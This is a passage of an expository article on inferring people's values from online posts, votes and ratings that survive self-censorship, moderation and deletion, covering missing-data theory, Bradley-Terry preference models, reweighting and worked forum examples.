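# Learning people's values from content that survives moderation, silence and departure

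## How views go missing, and what it means to identify a value

Researchers and companies often estimate what people value from what they write, vote for and rate online. A political scientist may count supporters and opponents of a policy on a forum, a retailer may average product ratings, and a developer may train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They all rely on surviving content, meaning posts, votes or ratings that somebody made, nobody removed, and were still available when the data were collected. The original population also includes people who stayed silent, people whose posts moderators removed, and people who left the site. Inferring the values of that whole population from surviving content is a statistical problem, and whether it can be solved depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the losses.

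In a hypothetical forum of 1,000 members, 500 approve of a proposal and 500 disapprove. Members who approve post about it with probability 0.4, members who disapprove with probability 0.2, and nobody posts twice. Moderators leave up 95% of the approving posts and 70% of the disapproving ones. The expected result is 200 approving posts, of which 190 survive, and 100 disapproving posts, of which 70 survive. Approving posts would then make up 190 of the 260 that survive, or 73%, even though only half the members approve.

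Statisticians use the term "selection mechanism" for whatever determines which views reach the data. It can also be called a filter, and it includes much more than moderation.

### The stages of loss

A member who disapproves may choose not to post that opinion. This is self-silencing, and it leaves no trace on the platform, so researchers have to ask people about it. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users in the United States, and interviewed 20 of them, about the gap between what they believe and what they post. They used one statistical model for the decision to stay silent and another for the size of the gap among those who did post. Anyone who counts posts needs to make the same separation, because a silent member drops out of the count, whereas a member who posts a softened opinion is counted with the wrong value. One respondent,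 afraid of being accused of antisemitism, described posting "more mild versions" of an opinion about Palestine. A minority of respondents reported exaggerating instead.

The member may also start writing something and then decide not to post it. Outsiders cannot see this, but the company that runs the site sometimes can. *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, a 2013 study, used Facebook's internal records of 3.9 million users over 17 days to measure content that people wrote and then held back. It found that 71% of them had done this at least once.

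Once the member posts, losses begin to leave public traces. Much of the research concerns Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own moderators. When moderators take down a post, a notice replaces it that reads "Sorry, this post has been removed by the moderators of r/[subreddit]" (quoted in Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*). In stored copies of Reddit comments, the text field of a removed comment reads "[removed]". *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses that string to count removals across some 50,000 subreddits, and compares the counts with moderator logs from the few subreddits that had chosen to make theirs public.

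Moderator logs contain more information than the markers do. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses 4.3 million logged actions from 24 subreddits, including approvals as well as removals, so it also shows when moderators decided to leave something up. Occasionally, researchers can even recover the text of removed comments. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers copied Reddit comments as users posted them, later identified the ones moderators had removed, and retrieved the text from their own copies. They collected about 4.6 million removed comments in ten months. Few datasets have anything comparable. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset built to study the effects of moderation, excludes removed posts because they are inaccessible and relies on comments from the same subreddits before and after a peak in removals.

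If moderators leave the post alone, its author may still delete it. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, studied three subreddits where people ask for personal advice and found that authors deleted roughly half of their submissions. Deletion on Reddit blanks the author's name along with the text, so an outsider can see little more than that somebody once posted there. Reagle's interviewees often gave reasons that had nothing to do with a change of opinion, such as a problem that had resolved itself, aggressive replies, or the chance that an acquaintance might look at their profile.

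People also leave altogether, which statisticians call attrition, and on a forum their departure can take away the name, the text or both. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes posts and comments whose author field has turned into "[deleted]" because the account no longer exists. Reagle also observed that Reddit itself apparently began to remove submissions by people who had closed their accounts, about 90 days after posting, a practice the company had not documented. A "[removed]" marker is therefore weaker evidence of a moderator's decision than it looks. According to *The anatomy of Reddit*, it is unclear what happened to deleted and removed text in Reddit's early years.

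Votes on posts that stay up reflect the views of people who never write, but combining those votes into one score loses information. A Reddit post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a post with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. The score also does not show what readers who didn't vote thought.

Finally, views can go missing during data collection, where timing matters. Pushshift, an outside archive on which much Reddit research relies, often collected posts within a day, but some users had already deleted theirs by then. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) describes a newer system that collects posts in real time through Reddit's official interface. Collectors also discard material on purpose. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026)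 keeps posts marked "[deleted]" or "[removed]" because they still show participation, but it drops any post whose parent is missing and any discussion whose opening post is gone, so a reply can be lost because of what happened to someone else's post.

### Censored and truncated data

Statisticians classify these losses as censoring or truncation. Data are censored when the analyst knows that a case exists but does not know its content, as with a "[removed]" marker. Data are truncated when the missing cases leave no record, so the analyst does not know how many there were. "Censored" in this sense does not imply that anyone suppressed speech. A post that its author deleted out of embarrassment is censored data if a marker remains, while self-censorship in the everyday sense usually produces truncated data.

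Whether data are censored or truncated depends on what the observer can see. In the invented forum, an outsider who collects posts and markers can see that 40 posts are gone, but not that 10 of them approved and 30 disapproved, so those posts are censored. The 700 members who never posted are truncated, because the outsider can't tell that they exist. If the outsider also had a membership list, those 700 would be censored, since each would be known to exist but have a view that nobody has recorded. Facebook's unposted drafts were censored data for Facebook and truncated data for everyone else. A researcher can also turn censored data into truncated data by deleting the markers, which is easy to do while cleaning a file and hard for later users to notice.

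### What counts as a value

Analysts of forum data use "value" much more narrowly than moral philosophers do, usually to mean one of two quantities. The simpler is a share, which is the proportion of a group that holds a given view, such as the 50% of members who approve of the proposal.

The other is a weight in a model of choice. Suppose people compare two options, A and B, and say which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, assigns each option a number called its utility, written u, and assumes that the chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

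log [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = u(A) − u(B)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If the utilities are equal, the odds are 1 to 1 and people choose each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the odds are about 2.72 to 1 and they choose A 73% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the model as a widely used way to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a reward score, which developers then train the chatbot to raise.

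The Bradley-Terry model also gives a simple first example of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The model's utilities are not identifiable, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every difference between them, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. As Liu and colleagues note, only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data. This particular failure does little harm, since a ranking needs only the differences.

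Even the differences are identifiable only under assumptions about who compares what. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a sufficient set of assumptions, two of which matter most here. Every comparison must have some chance of appearing in the data, and no unrecorded trait may influence both which comparisons people see and what they prefer. In the paper's example of a violation, medical experts ask a chatbot more specialised questions than other users do and also prefer more technical answers. Someone who pools the data could mistake the experts' preference for everyone's.

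### Two forums with the same surviving posts

Lost views cause a much more harmful failure of identifiability, because the share itself can't be identified. The retention rate of a view is the probability that a person's view of that kind ends up in the data. In the invented forum it is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for approval and 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 for disapproval. We can compare that forum with another in which a large majority really does approve and the filter treats everyone alike.

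| Approve / disapprove | Divided forum | Approving forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 500 / 500 | 731 / 269 |
| Probability of posting | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Probability that a post survives moderation | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.867 / 0.867 |
| Retention rate | 0.38 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Posts removed (rounded) | 10 / 30 | 29 / 11 |
| Surviving posts | 190 / 70 | 190 / 70 |

The forum with 50% approval and the one with 73% have the same surviving posts and the same total of 40 removal markers, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by counting.

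A larger forum would not help. With 260 surviving posts, the usual 95% margin of error around the figure of 73% is about 5 percentage points. With a thousand times as many members, the margin would shrink to less than a fifth of a point, but it would still be centred on 73%. An analyst of the divided forum would therefore be more confident in the same wrong figure.

Recovering the text of the 40 removed posts would show which views moderators removed, but not how many members on each side stayed silent. If 10 of those posts were approving and 30 disapproving, that would rule out the approving forum as the table describes it. The analyst would then know that members wrote 200 approving and 100 disapproving posts. But those posts could have come from 500 members on each side, posting at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, or from 667 approving and 333 disapproving members who all posted at a rate of 0.3.

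Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, state the general case for customer ratings, where the decision to leave a rating may depend on what the rating would have been. Write α(y) for the proportion of all customers who would give rating y and actually submit it, and π(y) for the probability that a customer who would give rating y submits it. The true share of customers with rating y is then

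P(Y = y) = α(y) / π(y)

More data make the estimate of α(y) more precise, but they cannot determine π(y), because nobody sees the ratings that customers kept to themselves. The only constraints are that each π(y) lies between 0 and 1 and that the resulting shares add up to one. Many sets of retention rates meet these constraints, and Chen and colleagues point out that the observed data cannot distinguish between any two of the resulting distributions.

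Write the equation once for approval and once for disapproval, divide one by the other, and a short rule follows:

observed odds = true odds × retention ratio

The retention ratio is the retention rate of one view divided by that of the opposing view. In the divided forum, the true odds are 1 and the ratio is 0.38 / 0.14 = 2.71, which gives the observed odds of 190 to 70. The approving forum produces the same observed odds with true odds of 2.71 and a ratio of 1. A forum where 700 of the 1,000 members disapprove would also produce these odds if the ratio were 6.33, so we can't tell from the surviving posts alone which side has the majority.

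The rule does not depend on the total amount of loss. A filter that discards 99% of each view leaves a smaller sample but the same odds, while a filter that discards very little can still mislead if nearly all of what it discards is on one side. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, provided the analyst calculates each one among the views that reached that stage. In the invented forum, the ratio is 2 for posting and 1.36 for moderation. Silence alone would have moved the apparent approval from 50% to 67%, and moderation alone would have moved it to 58%. Two stages can also cancel out if moderators remove a smaller share of posts from the side that posts less.

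In a Bradley-Terry model, the same distortion adds the logarithm of the ratio of the retention rates to the fitted difference in utility. Suppose people are indifferent between A and B on average, so the true difference is 0, but choices of A reach the data at a rate of 0.38 and choices of B at 0.14. The fitted difference will be log(0.38/0.14), or about 1. The distortion can be harder to detect with many options. If the chance that a comparison survives depends only on which option won it, each option's fitted utility shifts by the logarithm of its own retention rate, and the model fits the surviving comparisons as well as it would have fitted the complete set, so a good fit doesn't show that the utilities are correct.

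The rule assumes that a surviving post states its author's view correctly, so it does not cover the softened opinions that Wang and colleagues describe. A member who disapproves but posts lukewarm approval is counted as approving, and retention rates do not measure that error.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Analysts must assume something about the filter, and the standard vocabulary for such assumptions goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). The paper shows that Bayesian analysis, and related methods that use the likelihood alone, can safely ignore the process that made the data incomplete if the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern the loss are distinct from those the analyst wants to learn. These are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences.

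Views on a forum are missing at random if, once the analyst takes recorded characteristics into account, whether a view is missing does not depend on the view itself. The phrase is misleading, because such losses can still affect some people more than others. Reagle describes an example on r/relationship_advice, where an automatic program copies the text of any submission that becomes too popular into a comment, then removes it from the submission. A collector who gathers the submissions but not the comments will miss the popular ones, and if one opinion is more popular than another, it will be missing more often. But among submissions with the same recorded popularity, removal does not depend on the opinion, so the views are missing at random. The raw total is still wrong, but the data contain the information needed to correct it.

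Views are missing not at random when their loss depends on the view itself, even among people who are alike in every recorded respect. This happens when moderators remove a post because it disapproves of something, but would have kept an approving post written in the same tone by a similar member. It may also happen when people censor themselves. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) compared Twitter users in Hong Kong with a control group before and after the national security law of 2020. The Hong Kong users were over twice as likely to delete past posts, and they posted less often about politically sensitive topics. Critics of the government may well have deleted more than its supporters did, but the comparison does not quite establish this, because a post's topic does not reveal the opinion it expressed, and supporters may also have avoided sensitive topics.

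Textbooks usually add a third category, missing completely at random, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains as every case having the same probability of being missing. The approving forum, with its uniform rate of 0.26, fits that description. The same textbook chapter credits Rubin's 1976 paper with all three categories, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that the paper did not mention missing completely at random. They also show that Rubin's definition of missing at random concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors have required the condition to hold for every pattern that might have occurred. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, named the stricter condition "missing always at random" and cautioned that neither condition is in general a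 statement about conditional independence. The forum version above is such a statement, which is a reasonable simplification where each member's view appears or goes missing independently of everybody else's.

Seaman and colleagues make a remark that is more important in practice, that "missing at random" describes the analyst's hypothesised model of the loss and not necessarily the true process. In the table, losses are missing completely at random in the approving forum and missing not at random in the divided forum, yet the surviving posts are identical. An analyst who has only those posts and writes that the data are missing at random is making an assumption that no test on the posts could overturn.

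### Whose values

The analyst first has to specify whose values are in question. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) gives an example from trials of AIDS treatments that track patients' counts of a type of immune cell. It makes sense to ask what the later counts would have been for a patient who moves to another city, but it is much less clear that counts are "missing" after a patient dies. No statistical method can settle whether they are, because that depends on what the trial is meant to find out.

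Forum data raise the same difficulty in a milder form. The target population is the group whose values the analyst wants to learn, and the true answer for the invented forum depends on which group that is. Approval is 50% among all members and 67% among members who post. If the target is members who post, no views are lost to silence, so the retention ratio falls from 2.71 to 1.36. If the analyst wants to know the balance of opinion a visitor would read on the forum today, 73% is correct. The target could also be the moderators, and the posts they removed may well be more informative about them than the posts they left up. The analyst also has to decide whether to include people who have left the forum. A study of why members leave has to include them, while a study of what current members want perhaps should not.

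Even when the target is settled, the retention ratio is usually unknown, and researchers disagree about what to do next. Some think analysts can reweight the surviving data, counting kinds of people who are scarce in it more heavily until the sample resembles the target population. Others treat removals as evidence of values, since a decision to take something down reflects what somebody would not accept. A third group would model the filter, estimating how views go missing together with the views themselves. More cautious statisticians would report only the range of answers compatible with the data and with assumptions they are prepared to defend. Still others think it is better to collect different data, for example by surveying a random sample of members, including those who have never posted.

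## The view that surviving data can be reweighted

Analysts who work with surviving content can accept that the filter is biased, as long as they assume it works through things they can record, such as how long a member has belonged to the forum or how popular a post became. If they are right, reweighting recovers the correct total, and some quantities need no adjustment. The approach also avoids the cost of new surveys, because posts and votes already exist for thousands of communities that nobody has surveyed.

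### What upvoted content shows about values

Two recent studies of Reddit looked for values in content that earned approval, then compared the results with surveys. The main survey they used comes from *Making Online Communities ‘Better’* (2021), in which Weld, Zhang and Althoff asked 212 Reddit users what they liked best about their communities and what they would change. They sorted the 1,481 statements into 9 categories of value and 29 subcategories. Nearly half concerned the quality of content.

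Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Internet’s Hidden Values*, tried to find such values without asking anyone. They collected comments posted in 80 subreddits in 2016 and 2022, leaving out comments that moderators had written or removed, comments that users had deleted, and comments from closed accounts. They then drew 100 comments for each subreddit and year from those with scores in the top 5%, for a total of 16,000. They gave the language model GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords that would explain the upvotes. After grouping similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and judged that 77% of the extracted values were present in them.

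The extracted values covered 11 of the 29 subcategories in the members' survey. Some subcategories, such as those about a community's size, can't show up in the text of a comment, and the values covered 11 of the remaining 18. In a separate survey, moderators had named 21 attributes they wanted to encourage, and the values covered 14 of them.

That is a respectable result for a method that didn't ask anyone anything, but it only compares two lists. A match shows that a value appears somewhere in upvoted comments, not how many members hold it or how much weight they give it, which are usually the quantities an analyst wants. The method also missed the moderators' wish to create a safe environment, a gap we should expect with surviving content. People who value safety largely value the absence of harassment, and upvoted comments don't show that absence, especially after researchers have discarded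 everything that moderators took down. The language model may have acted as a further filter. It found nothing worth upvoting in 135 of the comments, most often because the language was offensive, although members had voted all of them into the top 5%.

A post's high score may also owe more to its author's reputation or the time of posting than to its content. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to separate these influences using 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. Within each subreddit, they predicted each post's chance of success from facts about its author, such as earlier scores, account age and how often moderators had removed the author's posts. They then compared the wording of successful and unsuccessful posts with similar predicted chances. Moving one standard deviation from narrow requests for help towards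 broad discussion prompts raised a post's odds of reaching the top quarter of scores by about 43%, and an equal increase in readability raised them by about 40%. Toxic wording lowered the odds by about 5%, and a high proportion of questions lowered them by about 30%.

These results agree with the surveys on quality and civility, since clear, specific and friendly writing did well. They agree less on participation, which members and moderators both said they valued, because posts full of questions did badly. *The Language of Approval* warns against treating rewards as values for this reason. Somebody who needs technical help has to ask a question, and a community may be glad to answer it without upvoting it. The estimates also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both how people write and how others receive it, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot test. They calculate that such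 a factor would have to be stronger than any they recorded to cancel the main effects. The results describe regular posters, because the researchers required every author to have posted during the first two weeks of May.

Public data that contain only measures of activity predict survey answers much less well. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, surveyed 2,769 people about 2,151 subreddits, then tried to predict each community's values from features such as its age and size. Given one community from the top quarter on some value and one from the bottom quarter, their model put the two in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasing the number of features from 14 to 74 did not help.

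### How reweighting works

None of these studies corrects for members who are missing from the data. Suppose another forum of 1,000 people has 600 long-standing members (group A) and 400 newcomers (group B). Newcomers are less likely to approve of the proposal, and their views are less likely to appear in the data. Within each group, though, approval and disapproval are equally likely to be filtered out.

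| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 600 | 400 |
| Members who approve | 450 (75%) | 100 (25%) |
| Retention rate | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Surviving posts, approve / disapprove | 180 / 60 | 10 / 30 |
| Weight given to each post | 2.5 | 10 |

Of the 280 surviving posts, 190 approve, so the raw share is 68%. The true share is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%.

In inverse-probability weighting, the analyst weights each surviving post by one divided by its chance of survival. Group A has a retention rate of 0.4, so each of its posts counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 members. Each post from group B counts as 10. The 180 approving posts in group A then represent 450 members and the 10 in group B represent 100, which gives the correct total of 550.

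Post-stratification reaches the same answer without retention rates, using the size of each group instead. The analyst calculates the share of approval among each group's surviving posts and averages the two shares in proportion to the membership:

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%

Either way, the analyst needs to know something about people who left no posts. Here a membership list with joining dates would be enough. It gives the size of each group, and dividing a group's surviving posts by its size gives its retention rate. In this case, the correction widens the 95% margin of error only slightly, from about 5.5 percentage points to 6.3, and centres the estimate on the right figure.

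Reweighted estimates quickly become less precise as retention rates fall. If only 1% of the newcomers' views survived, group B would contribute four posts, each standing for 100 members, and changing the view expressed in just one of them would move the forum's total by 10 points. Analysts often cap such extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but brings back some of the bias.

### The assumptions behind the weights

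Reweighting gives the right answer if views are missing at random within the groups and every kind of member has some chance of appearing in the data. Statisticians call the second condition positivity, or overlap.

To see what happens when views are not missing at random, suppose that disapproving newcomers have a retention rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, perhaps because moderators are harder on their posts. Group B now has 10 approving and 15 disapproving posts, so approval among newcomers looks like 40% instead of 25%. Post-stratification gives

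0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 40% = 61%

This is still better than the raw share, which has risen to 72%. Weighting has removed the error from losing newcomers, but not the error from losing disapproval among them.

Reweighting can also make an estimate worse when two errors happen to offset each other. If only 100 of group A's approving posts in the table survived, instead of 180, and everything else were unchanged, the raw share would be 110 out of 200, or exactly 55%. Reweighting would correct for the missing newcomers but not for the missing approving posts in group A, and would give 47.5%.

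An analyst can make the assumption more plausible by recording more about each member and post, because only unrecorded differences between groups bias the results. No amount of detail will help if moderators respond to the opinion itself, and there is evidence that they do on some forums.

Developers who rank language models by people's preferences rely on the same assumptions. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, study datasets in which people judge which of two models gave the better answer, and in which most possible comparisons are missing. Their method combines weights with predictions. For a simple share, it amounts to averaging the following quantity over all members:

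m(x) + [ s / π(x) ] × [ y − m(x) ]

Here m(x) is the predicted probability that a member with recorded characteristics x approves, and π(x) is the retention rate for such members. The value of s is 1 if the member's view survives and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval.

Suppose we apply this to the forum in the table with a deliberately poor prediction of 50% for everybody. In group A, 180 posts are above the prediction by 0.5 and 60 are below it by 0.5, so the differences sum to 60. Dividing by the retention rate of 0.4 gives 150, and dividing that by the 600 members adds 25 points, which raises the estimate for group A to 75%. In group B the same steps subtract 25 points and give 25%. Both estimates are right despite the poor prediction because the weights are correct, and they would also be right with bad weights if the prediction were correct.

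In simulations by Frauen and colleagues with 1,000 observations, the 95% confidence intervals for scores based on average win rates contained the true scores 94% of the time with the correction and 17% of the time with predictions alone. They also ranked 20 models using 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, but this could not test the method's assumptions because nobody knows the true ranking there. They acknowledge that very small selection probabilities make the method unstable, and that if preferences are missing for reasons that depend on the preferences themselves, debiasing alone can't remove the resulting error.

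### Distortions that need no correction

Some questions can be answered without weights. When loss depends only on recorded characteristics, the surviving members of each group are a fair sample of that group. In the table, 180 of group A's 240 surviving posts approve, the same 75% as among all its members. An analyst comparing long-standing members with newcomers can therefore use the surviving posts as they are, and needs weights only for the total. A regression of opinion on recorded characteristics also needs no weights, provided it has the right form. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will differ depending on which members survive.

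A more surprising result concerns filters that respond to the opinion itself. A logistic model describes how the log-odds of approval change with a characteristic x:

log [ P(approve) / P(disapprove) ] = a + b·x

The slope, b, measures how strongly x goes with approval, and the intercept, a, sets the general level. Suppose approving views survive at rate π₁ and disapproving views at rate π₀, whatever the value of x. The filter then multiplies the odds of approval by π₁/π₀ at every value of x, so among surviving posts

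log [ P(approve) / P(disapprove) ] = a + log(π₁/π₀) + b·x

The intercept shifts by the logarithm of the retention ratio, and the slope stays the same. Prentice and Pyke showed this in 1979 for case-control studies, in which researchers recruit a much larger fraction of the sick than of the healthy.

If the same two groups had the retention rates from the forum in the previous section, 0.38 for approval and 0.14 for disapproval, the expected surviving posts would be 171 approving and 21 disapproving in group A, and 38 and 42 in group B. Approval would appear to be 89% in group A and 48% in group B, when the true figures are 75% and 25%. But the odds of approval would still be nine times as high in group A as in group B, as they are among all members. An analyst who subtracted the percentages instead of comparing the odds would find a gap of 42 points, when the true gap is 50.

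*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (2019), a guide for epidemiologists, explains when such results hold. If missingness depends on the outcome alone, logistic slopes are unbiased, while linear regression slopes generally are not. A logistic slope is also unbiased when missingness depends on the outcome and the other characteristics the analyst adjusts for. An analyst who adjusts for subforum could therefore still measure how newcomers differ from long-standing members, even if moderators in one subforum were much stricter about disapproval than those in another, as long as each team of moderators treats newcomers and long-standing members alike. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, consider these results somewhat neglected and argue that researchers often expect bias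 where there would be none.

*The Language of Approval* uses the same property. It samples three less successful posts for each successful one, which changes the overall success rate but not the slopes. It also leaves out posts that scored between the median and the top quarter. This does affect the slopes, because they compare the top quarter with the bottom half rather than with all other posts.

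The slopes are wrong when the filter treats opinions differently in different groups. In the example where disapproving newcomers are retained at a rate of 0.05, the retention ratio is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The surviving odds of approval are then 3 in group A and 0.67 in group B. The odds therefore appear to be 4.5 times as high in group A, which is half the true figure of 9.

This can happen even if moderators ignore who is posting. Suppose they remove fierce disapproval and leave mild disapproval, while the analyst records only whether a post approves or disapproves. If newcomers who disapprove tend to be fiercer, moderators remove more of their disapproval, and the retention ratio again differs between the groups. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) studied a similar situation in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome led to biased estimates*,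 using algebra, simulations and data from a British cohort. They reduced a continuous outcome to two categories and let the chance of a complete record depend on both the continuous outcome and the characteristic of interest. The odds ratios were biased, though generally not by much.

Even where the slopes are correct, they support only relative comparisons, such as which members approve more than others. The overall share of members who approve depends on the intercept, which the filter has shifted by an unknown amount.

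There is a similar result for choices among several options. The Bradley-Terry model extends to longer menus if the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(choose i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The sum covers all the options on offer, so it cancels when we divide one option's probability by another's. The ratio between two options therefore does not depend on which others are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of readers would choose replies A, B and C as the best. If moderators remove C before anybody votes, the votes split 62.5% to 37.5% between A and B, which is still 5 to 3. McFadden used this property in 1978 to study how households choose where to live. There are too many homes to include them all in a model, but he showed that an analyst can estimate the utilities from the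 chosen home and a sample of the others.

This works only if the removal comes before the choice. If moderators delete a reply after people have voted for it, and the votes disappear with it, the loss depends on what people chose, and utilities shift as in the previous section.

People's choices also have to satisfy the independence condition, which they often don't when options are similar. Suppose 40% of readers prefer a reply that praises the proposal, and 30% prefer each of two nearly identical critical replies. If moderators remove one of the critical replies, the independence condition implies that praise will win by 57% to 43%. But most readers who preferred the removed reply will probably switch to the other critical one, and if they all do, criticism will win by 60% to 40%. An analyst who saw only that result would conclude that the remaining critical reply was more popular than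 the praise, although it was less popular when all three were available.

### Content that never survives

All of these methods fail for kinds of content that never survive. An inverse-probability weight is 1 divided by the retention rate, so a rate of zero gives no usable weight. The logistic shift, log(π₁/π₀), is infinite if one of the opinions never appears. And if moderators always remove a kind of reply before anyone can vote on it, there are no votes from which to estimate its utility.

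This failure can be easy to miss because the calculation may still run. Suppose that 100 of the 400 newcomers in the table all disapprove and write in a style that moderators always remove. Among the other 300 newcomers, 100 approve and 200 disapprove, and a tenth of each survive. The estimated approval is then 33% in group B and 58% across the forum, instead of the true forum total of 55%. The error arises because reweighting treats the 100 newcomers who never appear as if they approved at the same rate as the other 300. An analyst who recorded writing style and treated those 100 members as a separate group would notice the problem, because that group would have no posts to weight. Some methods for correcting thumbs-up feedback fill such gaps with prior information from outside the data, but that requires modelling the filter.

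Positivity is especially hard to satisfy for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that no dataset could contain every possible prompt and pair of answers, and that most pairs in a typical dataset have at most one judge. They therefore propose a weaker condition. If people's preferences depend on a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, every combination of those features only needs some chance of appearing. An analyst can then predict preferences about new texts from preferences about old texts with the same features.

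Even the weaker condition fails when two features always occur together. In one of their examples, questions about professional topics tend to receive formal answers. If they always did, nobody could tell from the data whether people liked the formality or the topic. Moderation can create similar gaps. If moderators remove all blunt criticism, the data may contain polite criticism and blunt praise, but no evidence of how readers would receive blunt criticism. A model will still predict their response, typically by assuming that bluntness has the same effect in criticism as in praise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the value of one feature often depends on another, which is a reason to doubt such assumptions. For instance, readers may want a summary to be more concise than a short story.

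### Why more data do not solve the problem

We have already seen that a larger forum leaves the same wrong figure in place. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why by writing the error of any sample average as the product of three factors:

sample average − population average = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of views in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's view and whether that view is in the data. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data arose, provided the recorded views are accurate.

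In the forum of the previous section, where 500 members approve and 500 disapprove, 260 posts survive, so f is 0.26. If we count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, σ is 0.5. The correlation between approving and being present is 0.27, and the error is

0.27 × 1.69 × 0.5 = 0.23

which is the difference between the apparent 73% and the true 50%.

A random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the squared error of the surviving data tells us how large a random sample would be equally accurate:

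equivalent random sample ≈ f / [(1 − f) × ρ²]

For the forum this comes to 4.7, so the 260 surviving posts are about as informative about the members' views as the answers of five randomly chosen members. The formula does not include the number of members, so all the surviving posts from a larger forum with the same retention rates would be no more informative.

Much smaller correlations are enough to greatly reduce a sample's accuracy. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Random sampling from all eligible voters would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.00007, because it keeps the correlation near 1/√N in a population of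 N people. Other ways of collecting data don't guarantee this.

A large sample does help when it includes almost everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a sample of 99% of a population will have almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased, but that even a small bias is very hard to overcome when the sample covers much less of the population. Forum data rarely cover close to 99% of members, since most may never post on a given subject.

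Good weights reduce the correlation, ρ, between a member's view and how much that member counts in the data, which extra data of the same kind cannot do. In the example where disapproving newcomers have a retention rate of 0.05, the 265 surviving posts give an estimate about as accurate as 9 random answers would. Weighting cuts the error from 17 points to 6, and if we count only this remaining bias, the same posts are as accurate as nearly 70 random answers. We can calculate these figures only because we invented the forum and know what its missing members think. An analyst of a real forum does not know ρ and has to judge from other evidence how much of it the weights have removed.

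## The view that removals are themselves evidence of values

Some researchers treat removals as evidence of values instead of trying to correct for them by reweighting the surviving posts. A moderator who takes down a post has decided that it does not belong there, so a collection of removals is evidence of what somebody would not accept. Surviving content is a poor source of this evidence. The search for values in upvoted comments missed the moderators' wish for a safe environment, which shows up mostly in what they take down. A removal is also more deliberate than a vote. A reader may upvote a post because its author is well known, but a moderator has to single out a particular post and act on it.

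### Norms recovered from removed comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, inferred the norms of 100 large subreddits from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* uses the same collection. Researchers copied comments as users posted them, so the collection preserves the text of those that moderators removed within 24 hours. It covers May 2016 to March 2017 and leaves out comments that users deleted themselves.

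The researchers discarded over a million of the 4.6 million comments because they were replies to other removed comments. Moderators often remove a whole exchange after removing the comment that started it, so a reply's removal does not necessarily mean that anyone objected to it. The researchers also dropped non-English subreddits and any with fewer than 5,000 removed comments.

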